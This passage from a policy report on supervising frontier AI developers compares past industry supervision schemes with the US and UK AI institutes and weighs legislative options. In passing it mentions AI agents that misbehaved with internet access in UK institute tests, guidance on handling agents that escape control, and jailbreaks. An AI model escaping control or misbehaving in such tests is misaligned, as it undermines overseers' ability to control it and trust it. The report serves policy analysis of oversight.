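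Plants did improve greatly. Around 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the commission tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and owners had strong financial reasons to keep their plants running. Outsiders also cannot check most of INPO's work. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the commission withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, partly because companies might otherwise stop sharing such material.

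INPO has not been replaced, and after the Chernobyl disaster, operators around the world founded a similar association that now arranges peer reviews in many countries. Of the three cases, INPO is the best evidence that companies will accept continuing review of their management and culture without a law that specifically requires it. But INPO is a private body owned by its members, so a government institute would have to put the same pressure on companies without the sense of shared membership.

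### The three cases compared

| | SEC programme | Bank of England before 1979 | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why firms joined | Access to Europe and a new way to calculate capital | Recognition, emergency loans and standing in the City | Fear of another company's accident; later, insurance |
| What the supervisor saw | Detailed risk reports, but not what boards thought about risk | Trusted banks' plans and managers; little of secondary banks | Daily work, management and culture at every plant |
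| What it could require | Reports and access; staff believed they could order more capital | Very little by law; it could withhold recognition | A plan to correct findings, backed by ratings and premiums |
| What happened under strain | Two of five banks collapsed and a third sold itself within six months or so | A rescue that peaked at almost £1,300 million | One company resisted for years, until the regulator shut its plant |
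| What replaced it | Federal Reserve supervision of the two survivors | The Banking Act 1979 | Nothing; it works beside the licensing regulator |

### Which conditions frontier developers share

There are so few frontier AI firms that an official can know each of them well, as the Bank's Principal knew the leading bankers. But the SEC supervised only five banks and still lost track of its findings, while INPO began with dozens of companies. Having few firms makes supervision manageable, but it also makes each firm harder to replace, so the supervisor has more to lose by offending one.

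AI developers share an interest in preventing one another's accidents, but it is much weaker than the one power companies had after Three Mile Island. Most of those companies sold electricity in separate territories, so they gained no customers when another company had an accident. AI developers compete directly. When the American government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the order applied to that model, and a business that needed a replacement could buy one from a competitor. If a disaster led governments to restrict every advanced model, all developers would suffer for one developer's accident, but they may not act on that risk until such a disaster happens.

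Competition also makes INPO's inspection teams hard to copy. A power company could lend an experienced engineer to inspect another company's plant without giving away much of commercial value. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see highly valuable research, and competition lawyers would object to some of what the two companies might discuss. An institute would therefore have to use its own staff or independent assessors such as METR. It could still hold an annual meeting like INPO's and show the chief executives how each company had responded to its findings. With only three or four companies in the ranking, even one in the middle would be noticed, though the companies would first have to trust each other not to leak the results.

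The most important missing condition is a regulator with powers to fall back on if voluntary supervision fails. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close Peach Bottom. The SEC already had legal powers over the investment banks' broker-dealers, and the Bank of England could withdraw recognition and credit. Britain has no clear equivalent for AI models. The export controls that the American government used against Fable 5 serve national security, so a developer with a poor safety culture has no particular reason to expect to face them.

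A developer also loses little by leaving an access agreement compared with the value of a major launch, as in the repeated-game model. A power company that left INPO could lose the insurance it needs to operate. An AI safety institute cannot create an equivalent penalty alone, but insurers could offer cheaper liability cover to developers that accept continuing review, and large customers such as banks and hospitals could require that review in their contracts.

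Government purchasing seems the obvious way to encourage developers to accept continuing review, since ministries already buy from them. The neutrality clause in Google DeepMind's memorandum makes this harder with that company. To reward continuing review fairly, ministers would have to make it a published condition for every supplier of advanced AI and apply it to Google on the same terms as its rivals.

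European regulators could give developers another incentive, as they did for the investment banks. If they accepted a British or American institute's review in place of some of their own checks on advanced models, a developer would save time and money by agreeing to the review. The institute should confirm the developer's status only after completing the first review, to avoid repeating the SEC's mistake.

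## Keeping the institute independent, staffed and in place

A developer that accepts continuing review needs some assurance that the reviewers will still be there next year, and the American government has provided little. Between June 2025 and November 2026 it renamed its institute twice, went through two directors in about three months, and told the staff to stop publishing reports on the models they reviewed. As far as outsiders can tell, developers kept handing over models throughout.

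### The American institute since 2025

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the first new name in June 2025 and called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. NIST now says the institute's mission includes serving as industry's main point of contact in government and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Bank supervisors sometimes have a similar second duty. Parliament told the Prudential Regulation Authority in 2023 to support British competitiveness but ranked that aim below the safety of banks, whereas nobody has ranked the American institute's aims.

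In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had recently worked at Anthropic, to run the institute, but Burns lasted four days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that a department official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in, and that people attributed this partly to its hostility towards Anthropic. The replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. The department gave CyberScoop no reason and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, the acting head. A developer negotiating with the institute between April and July would have dealt with three heads.

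The institute stopped publishing reports on its model reviews in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal story that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to pause the reports while the government carried out that month's executive order. The institute continued testing internally. In May, the Commerce Department had removed the details of the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements from its website without explanation.

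The institute kept publishing, though later news reports gave the impression that it had fallen silent. After the pause, it released assessments of two Chinese models, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and, with the UK institute, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In October it published NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives voluntary advice on handling AI agents that escape control. In November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much a model helps people do things they otherwise could not.

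Every model assessment on NIST's publications list since June concerns a Chinese model. The public can therefore read the institute's recent assessments of companies that have no announced agreement with it, but not of the five that do.

Even the Chinese assessments became less complete. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the institute to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results as appropriate. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that the latest evaluations left this out. Khanna also asked the department to justify the loss of two directors, the removal of the agreements from the website and the block on reports, and wanted answers by 1 September. A member of the minority party cannot force a department to answer such questions.

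On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to co-manage the institute. If both reports are right, the institute's senior staff would answer to one of the people who had stopped its publications.

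### Would closeness to the White House help?

In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, said that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics quoted in the story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), feared that the White House might politicise decisions on subjects such as bioweapons, or that findings might be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Others replied that being closer to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

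The reply deserves to be taken seriously, because the institute had little influence from inside NIST. A White House official gave this as the reason for the move, citing trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department. Even a careful finding protects nobody if no decision-maker reads it. But prominence helps only if findings reach decision-makers unaltered, and the only public evidence on that, the June pause, isn't encouraging. There is no public example of an official rewriting a result, though an outsider would have difficulty finding one while the reports remain unpublished.

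A useful test of the institute's independence is who can edit its reports. The institute gains an audience when the three officials take the testers' findings to the White House, provided nobody there can change the text. If the White House does change a draft, the institute has lost its independence, whatever happens to its budget.

### The licence order of June 2026

The Commerce Department also controls exports, and it has used that power against a company whose models its institute tests. On 12 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about Claude Fable 5, launched three days earlier, and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, quotes the order to suspend access by "any foreign national", in or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company would need a licence to restore that access.

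Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. The department lifted the controls on 1 July. According to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), lawyers noted that export controls had never before restricted a live AI service. The order's literal wording also covered British officials testing the models for the UK institute.

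The American institute seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and Fall was briefed on what it could do. According to Transformer, the test and briefing had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that when Amazon had concerns about safety at Anthropic, its point of contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing.

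The episode could back voluntary supervision with a threat of compulsion, which it has lacked. RUSI calls the order a reminder that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded", and a developer that knows this will be more reluctant to refuse a test.

A developer will also hesitate to volunteer bad news. The June order followed a disagreement over a jailbreak, the kind of flaw that developers and institutes had been finding and fixing together. Suppose a developer discovers a new jailbreak and sees a 2% chance that, if it tells the institute, the department will take the product off the market, at a cost of $200 million. Telling the institute would bring free help with the repair, but the expected cost would be $4 million, twice what the whole relationship was worth per quarter in the earlier invented example. A prudent lawyer would advise waiting to tell the institute until the patch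 was ready.

It also becomes hard to tell whether a company has really consented. RUSI points out that without a shared standard each developer negotiates alone, and that a developer the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse access. The government had given Anthropic that label after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic's cooperation might reflect goodwill, fear or both, and an official could not tell which from the record of access.

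Published powers would make a government's behaviour easier to predict. RUSI contrasts the American arrangement with the European Union's AI Office, which has legal powers to demand information and evaluate models. But RUSI adds that developers hesitate to give the office access because it is a regulator. Under a clear law, a company knows what it risks by admitting a problem, but is still reluctant to admit it.

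An institute can reduce the problem with a written rule on which findings it passes to export-control officials. The rule cannot bar all sharing, since no government would agree to ignore an imminent attack. It could set a severity threshold below which findings stay with the testers, name the person who decides, and require the institute to tell the company the same day it passes a finding on.

### The British institute and Parliament

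The UK's AI Security Institute is in a much better position. It reports long-term funding commitments on top of its £66 million a year, priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and backing from the prime minister's office. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. According to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart.

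Much of that influence is personal, however. Rishi Sunak obtained the first promises of access, and a prime minister with other interests could let them lapse. Britain changed prime minister in 2026, and the institute kept its name and its access to models. It probably helped that Kanishka Narayan was AI minister in both January and October. But by September his posts were in the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while a secretary of state at DSIT had signed the Google DeepMind memorandum. An official who relies on that memorandum should ask the new department to confirm in writing that it still stands.

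The memorandum's 36-month term helps somewhat, because a new minister would have to decide to abandon it early. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda have no term, so a minister could ignore them.

The Commons Business and Trade Committee has had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. It asked for one in July 2026 as part of an inquiry into AI and work. The institute did not respond properly until September, and then offered a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. The committee's chair wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that this "was not a trivial request" and demanded a reply by 15 September (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

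This may have been only a scheduling mix-up at an institute with a new director. It matters because the committee had already heard in July that testers had too little time with some models, and it had to rely on the minister's answer when the people who ran those tests could have explained what they had missed. An institute that wants developers to answer findings within 30 days should be able to offer Parliament a date within the same period.

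### Recruiting from the developers

Few people know how to test frontier models, and many learned at the companies that build them. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI. The UK institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Paul Christiano, who heads AI safety at the American institute, previously led OpenAI's work on aligning models.

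Staff hired from AI developers know where a developer might cut corners, because they have worked under the same deadlines. They may also have friends at the developer, own shares in it, or hope to return. If a tester who owns $800,000 of a developer's shares decides that its launch can go ahead, the decision may be right, but a competitor would have good reason to doubt it.

Burns' removal shows the opposite danger. If ministers treat experience at one developer as a sign of disloyalty, they will lose good candidates and teach the rest to keep quiet about their politics. It is fairer to apply the same rules to staff from every developer. For example, new staff could sell their shares before they start, take no part in findings on a former employer for two years, and wait a year before joining a company they have examined.

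Such a rule has a drawback when there are so few developers. If a third of a team came from one company, the institute could not keep all of those people away from the company's models and still test the models well. It could instead use their knowledge by letting them run the tests, but have a colleague with no connection to the company make the final judgement.

### The cost of six people at six companies

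METR has six staff at Anthropic. If a public institute placed six of its own staff at each of six developers, it would need 36 people. At an assumed $300,000 each for pay, benefits and overheads, they would cost $10.8 million a year, which is more than the American institute's regular budget of $10 million.

ABC News puts that budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's, while Transformer says the UK institute has almost six times as much funding. The difference comes mainly from a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which the American institute is spending over two years and which brings this year's total to about $15 million. The table uses the regular budget, because permanent posts can't rely on a loan, and converts £66 million to about $88 million at an assumed $1.33 to the pound.

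| Arrangement | People | Cost a year | Share of US budget ($10 million) | Share of UK budget (about $88 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two residents at each of three developers | 6 | $1.8 million | 18% | 2% |
| Six residents at each of three developers | 18 | $5.4 million | 54% | 6% |
| Six residents at each of six developers | 36 | $10.8 million | 108% | 12% |
| The same, with 18 staff at headquarters | 54 | $16.2 million | 162% | 18% |

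The last row is the most realistic, since somebody has to read the residents' reports, compare the companies and follow up on the findings. The SEC's programme failed at much of this work. Even with the loan, the American institute does not have the resources for it, and would have to stop testing models altogether to try.

The UK institute could fund the residents but would struggle to staff the positions. Thirty-six residents would take up to a third of its technical staff, who also run its tests. It could hire more people, but the companies would be competing for the same candidates. The American institute has less than a third as many staff as the UK institute, so a full set of residents might require more people than it now employs.

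A bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the American institute's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed when Transformer reported on the bill in July. That would cover the 54 people and leave $3.8 million for everything else. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the institute more money. The support is welcome, but if the institute's budget depends on lobbying by a company it tests, it has another reason to avoid offending that company.

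The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests a different way to add staff. The Commerce Department would sponsor a federally funded research centre, which an outside organisation would run under contract. Such centres can usually hire faster and pay more than a government department. They would be better suited to testing and research than to judging a company's controls, because a public official should sign that judgement.

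### Safeguards with and without a law

Ministers and directors could adopt the following measures now:

1. Publication. The institute states in advance what it will publish about each model and when. It keeps a record, open to the legislature, of every request from a minister or White House official to delay or change a report.
2. Separation. A written rule governs which findings go to officials who control exports or buy software, as described above.
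3. Tenure. The director receives a fixed term, and the minister promises to give the legislature reasons for ending it early.
4. Conflicts of interest. The rules on shares, former employers and later jobs apply equally to staff from every developer.
5. Parliament. The director offers the relevant committee two dates a year, both in sitting weeks.
6. Foreign access. The University of Surrey's researchers recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Britain could ask the United States to exempt the UK institute's testers from any future export order.

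Whoever adopts these measures can also drop them. Officials stopped the American reports in June with only an instruction. Still, a minister who breaks a published rule has to do so in public, which is more awkward than breaking an unwritten expectation.

Only a legislature can stop a later government from closing the institute by decree, fund it through compulsory fees on developers, or impose a duty to publish that ministers cannot waive. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the American institute's present role into law. According to Transformer, this would probably shield the institute somewhat from political influence and help it attract staff.

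A statute might protect the American institute's director from dismissal less than it appears to. In 2020 and 2021 the Supreme Court struck down laws that limited the president's power to dismiss the heads of two agencies, each run by a single director. The institute's director is a more junior official, so the same reasoning may not apply, but Congress would be unwise to rely on job security alone. It could require the institute's staff to send their findings to a congressional committee on fixed dates, in classified form where necessary, a duty that would survive a change of director.

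## Deciding what needs a law

Ministers can keep the agreements with AI developers voluntary, make access for testing compulsory, give the institute the full powers of a supervisor, or create a separate regulator and leave the institute as its technical adviser. Britain has debated these options since 2024 without choosing one. Most of the debate is about access to models, but the failures of 2026 are a stronger argument for powers over how the companies run themselves.

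### The British debate since 2024

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned legislation, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". By the end of November 2026 they had not introduced a bill on frontier models.

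In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he had "seen no reason" to think that the UK institute needed a different legal design to improve its access, though he would keep the question under review (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether the government had finished looking for gaps in the regulation of AI. Narayan said he had not seen an analysis that covered AI as a whole. He pointed to online safety, where the government had found one gap and asked Parliament for powers to close it.

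By July Narayan was more open to a law. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records him as "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing for the institute. But he thought the result mattered more than the mechanism, and he knew of no country outside the United States that had obtained early access to models by statute. When Charlie Maynard, a member of the committee, suggested that Britain could not stop a model's release, Narayan agreed. He added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either, so the country should prepare to withstand harm as well as try to prevent it.

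That is a reasonable argument against relying on a power to block models, but a poor one against a power to examine them, because the institute can already test a Chinese model whose weights are public. It needs a company's consent only for the closed models that a law on access would cover.

Five days after that hearing, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identified harm, according to MLex. In September the human rights committee also called for a new law and an oversight body "with teeth", as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British protection. They include the lack of a legal right of access to models,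 compulsory incident reports and a power to halt a release, as well as too little control over how companies use models internally and weak protection for whistleblowers.

Andy Burnham's government, formed in the summer of 2026, has not chosen among these ideas. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that in September the government rejected a ban on superintelligence that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked it to support. A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

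In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He argued that laws need the support of expert institutions, using the example of the four factory inspectors whom Britain appointed in 1833. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The example also shows that expert institutions need legal powers, because Parliament had given the inspectors the right to enter a working mill without the owner's consent.

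On 30 November the prime minister published a letter in which the institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham then proposed four international principles, which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. One is that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should check how developers manage risks, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

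At home, the UK government still relies on companies' consent. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with evaluations. It also promises to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As the government describes the bill, essential services such as hospitals would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but if an AI agent carried out the attack, the agent's developer would have no matching duty. Ministers are also considering how to identify serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Woollacott's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026).

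### Keeping the agreements voluntary

The best argument against changing the law is that the institute already sees most of the important models. Officials can change a voluntary test in a week, while Parliament might need a year to amend a definition that a new kind of model has made useless. Ministers could also improve the current agreements without a vote by turning them into contracts with fixed terms, deadlines and a right to interview staff.

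Such contracts could supply much of what a supervisor needs, including some access to governance and culture, but only at companies that sign them. A developer that doesn't sign risks little more than embarrassment, and ministers have been reluctant to cause even that. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access before release. Two years later, Narayan would not give regular updates on which models the institute had tested.

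### Making only testing compulsory

A law on testing could be short. It would apply the same rules to every developer, so a cautious company would not lose time to a rival that skipped the tests. It could also end disputes about shortened testing periods by setting the number of days.

As eWeek pointed out, a testing duty has to specify whether it covers only the model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access. The agents that misbehaved in the UK institute's July tests had internet access, and testing the same models without it would not have revealed the problem. A workable clause might read: "At least 30 days before anyone outside the company can use a new model in the United Kingdom, the developer must give the institute the model, with and without its safeguards, together with the tools it will be sold with." This would still not cover models that only the company's staff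 use, unless the deadline were tied to the start of internal use.

Companies might respond to a law by providing only what it required. No clause could list everything that engineers find useful to share, such as the non-public tools that OpenAI and Anthropic have supplied.

The bigger weakness is that a company could hand over its model on time, receive an alarming result and lawfully launch the model the next day. Parliament could also require the company to answer each finding in writing, which would be a small burden. But the law would still cover only models, and the institute would not learn who had approved the launch or why.

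### Full powers for the institute

If the institute became a supervisor, the people who found a weakness could also require the company to correct it. Information would not get lost between two organisations, and Britain would need only one team of scarce experts.

To examine governance and culture, the institute would need a suitable legal duty on developers and powers to enforce it. The business committee thought a statutory duty to prevent harm might be necessary. That kind of duty is most useful after something has gone wrong, so a supervisor also needs a duty that covers how the company is organised, like the general rule on which the Dutch central bank bases its culture reviews. One sentence might be enough: "A developer must organise itself so that it can identify and control serious risks from its models, including models that only its staff use." The institute could then ask about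 bonuses or failed requests for a delay, because they affect whether the company controls its risks.

However, becoming a supervisor would change the institute greatly. Its decisions could be challenged in court, so researchers would have to keep evidence to a legal standard and sometimes testify. Some of them joined to do science with the companies, and that collaboration would be awkward if the institute could fine developers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, already described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as demands for regulation grew.

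### A separate regulator with the institute as adviser

The Ada Lovelace Institute and Ritchie both favour a new regulator. Ritchie's main argument is that developers, unlike the businesses that use their models, can fix problems in them. If a model is too easy to jailbreak, the state can ask its developer to correct this once, rather than asking thousands of businesses that cannot change the model. British law already regulates both a product and its use in the case of cars, with rules on seat belts as well as on how people drive.

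The two proposals may differ in how much of a company's conduct they would cover. The three powers that MLex lists for the Ada Lovelace Institute's regulator all concern models and their release. Ritchie proposes enforcing the commitments that developers made in Seoul, which also cover internal accountability and sufficient resources for safety. A regulator that enforced all of them could therefore ask about governance, and companies would find it hard to object to rules they had already accepted in public.

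A second body would cost more, but it would not compete with the institute for every recruit, because it would need examiners, lawyers and specialists in group behaviour and could leave model testing to the institute. The two bodies would have to agree on who follows up each finding. When the SEC moved inspections from one of its offices to another, it lost track of its findings on investment banks.

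The table shows what each choice could supply. The last two columns are based on the assumption that Parliament places a duty on developers about how they organise themselves and has the supervisor enforce it.

| Condition | Voluntary agreements | Compulsory testing only | Institute with full powers | Separate regulator, institute as adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assured entry | Only under a binding contract, until it ends | Yes, for models | Yes | Yes |
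| 2. Whole firm | If the company agrees | No | Yes | Yes, through the regulator |
| 3. Continuity | While relations are good | Mainly around releases | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Documents and people | If the company agrees | Technical documents | Yes | Yes, through the regulator |
| 5. Judgement | If ministers ask for one | On models | Yes | By the regulator, using the institute's evidence |
| 6. Follow-up | Advice, or a contractual duty to reply | Only if the law adds a duty to reply | Yes | Yes |
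| 7. Consequence of refusal | Publicity or loss of help | For refusing a test, but not for ignoring the result | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Independence | Rules that ministers can drop | The same, unless the law adds protection | If the law protects the institute | If the law protects both bodies |
| Reaches governance and culture? | By consent | No, models only | Yes | Yes |

### Would companies tell a regulator less?

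Companies might stop telling the institute about their problems if a regulator could use that information against them. Ritchie considers this a serious objection, but not a reason to do nothing.

Ritchie proposes keeping the institute and the regulator separate, with strict limits on what they share. Companies already trust the institute not to pass confidential information to the competition authority or to Ofcom, the communications regulator. However, Narayan told the human rights committee that the institute and Ofcom often spoke, so that Ofcom could use its powers earlier in a model's development. Developers have continued to cooperate, which suggests that they can tolerate some contact between the institute and a regulator if they know what stays private.

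Ritchie also argues that financial services solved this problem decades ago. They largely did, but without separating the two jobs. The Prudential Regulation Authority both receives confidential information from banks and fines them. It makes silence risky by requiring banks to volunteer anything a supervisor would reasonably expect to know. In 2017 it fined the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ £17.85 million for not being open with it about an enforcement action in New York. It can also cut a bank's fine by up to half if the bank gives an early and full account of its own failings.

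In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 also makes it a crime for officials to disclose a firm's confidential information without permission, with certain listed exceptions. If a bank contests a penalty, the decision goes to a committee whose members did not supervise or investigate the bank. AI developers would value a protection that American law gives banks, which can show their lawyers' advice to a federal supervisor and still keep it from everyone else, including customers who sue them.

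Aviation is a closer precedent for what Ritchie proposes. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited American pilots to report their own mistakes, but many did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which had no such power, took over the reports the following year. It removes names before sharing lessons, and the FAA normally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly. The scheme works partly because there are so many pilots. If the institute told a regulator that an unnamed developer's monitoring had failed, the regulator would have only a handful of companies to suspect.

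If an institute advises the regulator, the same testers could learn a company's secrets and later help build a case against it. The law could distinguish information a company volunteers from evidence the regulator compels. The institute would keep volunteered information to itself for a fixed period, and the regulator would order a new test under its own powers if it wanted evidence for a penalty.

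Suppose a developer tells the institute on 3 March that a safety filter has failed, and has 14 days to repair it. If the filter works again by 17 March, the regulator does not receive the details. Otherwise, the institute reports the fault to the regulator, which can then act. The institute would also have to report any immediate threat to life. This arrangement would give companies a reason to disclose faults early, but they would lose its protection if they did not make repairs in time.

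Some candour would probably still be lost, especially the informal remarks that engineers make when nobody is taking notes. A regulator could make up for part of the loss by demanding documents that no company would volunteer. The objection therefore justifies careful rules on sharing, but not leaving the regulator without powers.

### Power over foreign companies

Most of the developers Britain would want to supervise are American or Chinese. Narayan accepted in July that this limited what ministers could do. British officials cannot use a British warrant to enter an office in San Francisco, and another American export order like the one of June 2026 could stop even a willing company from complying with British law. In July 2026 researchers told Parliament that Britain cannot rely on continued access to the most advanced systems, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers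 warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

Ofcom has already had trouble enforcing British law against a foreign company. In October 2025 it fined the American website 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a legal demand for information. 4chan refused to pay, and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. The law is easier to enforce against frontier developers because they have staff, offices and customers in Britain, and want to sell to banks and governments. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

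The size of the British market limits how much pressure a law can apply. In the earlier invented example, a model earns $50 million a week in profit and a finding would cost $100 million to act on. If Britain accounts for 4% of the profit, blocking the model there costs the company $2 million a week. The block would have to last 50 weeks before it cost as much as the repair, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model. If the European Union accounted for another 20% and acted together with Britain, the company would lose $12 million a week, and the loss would match the cost of the repair in just over eight weeks.

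Parliament could make fines larger by setting them as a share of worldwide revenue. But a fine worth many years of British profit would give the company a reason to leave the country instead of paying.

How much this matters depends on the harm. Ritchie points out that Britain could ban a model that is too easily prompted into sexual conversations with children, even if the United States allowed it. But a ban would not stop a virus that somebody designed abroad with a banned model from reaching Britain.

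A British supervisor could therefore examine Google DeepMind much as it would a bank, but would have to supervise the American companies through conditions of sale. For instance, a developer might have to agree to a yearly review of its release decisions before selling its most capable models to British businesses. The American government would probably object, since the American institute's tasks include opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Britain would be in a stronger position if its allies imposed the same condition at the same time.

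### The bills before Congress

The American government does have authority over most of these companies. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals for using it, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article from that month in Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

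The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to continuing supervision. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could follow decisions between releases and meet the people making them. How much they learned about governance and culture would depend on which documents and interviews the final text guaranteed them. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so a law passed in January 2027 would not have much effect until the middle of 2028.

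Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That would give officials great influence just before a launch, when repairs are most expensive, and less reason to watch the company at other times. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Its regulator could still block a dangerous model, but companies would know less in advance about what the regulator expected of them.

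All three would put the regulator in the department that imposed the June export controls and dismissed a director of the American institute after four days. A statute would give the regulator powers over companies, but it would also need to protect the regulator's findings and staff from the department.

If one of the bills passed, Britain might gain more from an agreement to share the American test results than from its own power to compel tests, because American evaluators would have the legal access in California that British officials lack.

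### The European statute and its voluntary code

The European Union has combined a law with a voluntary code. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office oversees these duties. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Models already on the European market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

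The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model through a technical connection or its source code, and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are far stronger than either institute's. But the Commission evaluates a model mainly when it still lacks information after requesting a company's documents, or when it suspects a serious risk. The Act does not provide for anyone to monitor each company throughout the year.

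Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act but has to show its compliance in other ways.

That chapter goes further into culture than any published British or American agreement. Signatories promise to give safety staff enough resources and to promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of such a culture include leaders who accept being challenged, incentives that discourage excessive risk, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. A Dutch bank supervisor would recognise nearly all of these signs. The Commission cannot fine a company simply for breaking the code, but a company that ignores the code has to prove that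 it meets its legal duties in some other way.

Britain could copy this structure without copying the whole Act. Parliament would pass the one-sentence duty on how developers organise themselves, and the institute would work with the companies to write a code explaining how to meet it. The code could change every year as models changed, while the duty stayed the same. Either the institute or a new regulator would still need the power to enforce the duty.

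### When to move from one choice to the next

Ministers could publish in advance which events would make them change their approach. An outsider should be able to confirm each event. The numbers below are starting points.

1. From voluntary agreements to compulsory testing. Within 12 months, developers refuse a test or allow fewer than 14 days for two models, and no foreign government told them to.
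2. From testing to supervision of the whole company. A serious finding is still uncorrected 60 days after the institute reported it, while customers are using the model. A serious incident that began in a company's own tests or internal use should also count, because a test of the finished model could not have prevented it.
3. From one body to two. After the institute gains powers, companies clearly reduce what they volunteer, for example by cancelling regular meetings or withdrawing non-public tools.

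The events of 2026 only partly meet the condition for compulsory testing. Anthropic withheld two models from the UK institute in September, but this probably does not count, because the White House wanted to review them first. The short testing windows for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 might count.

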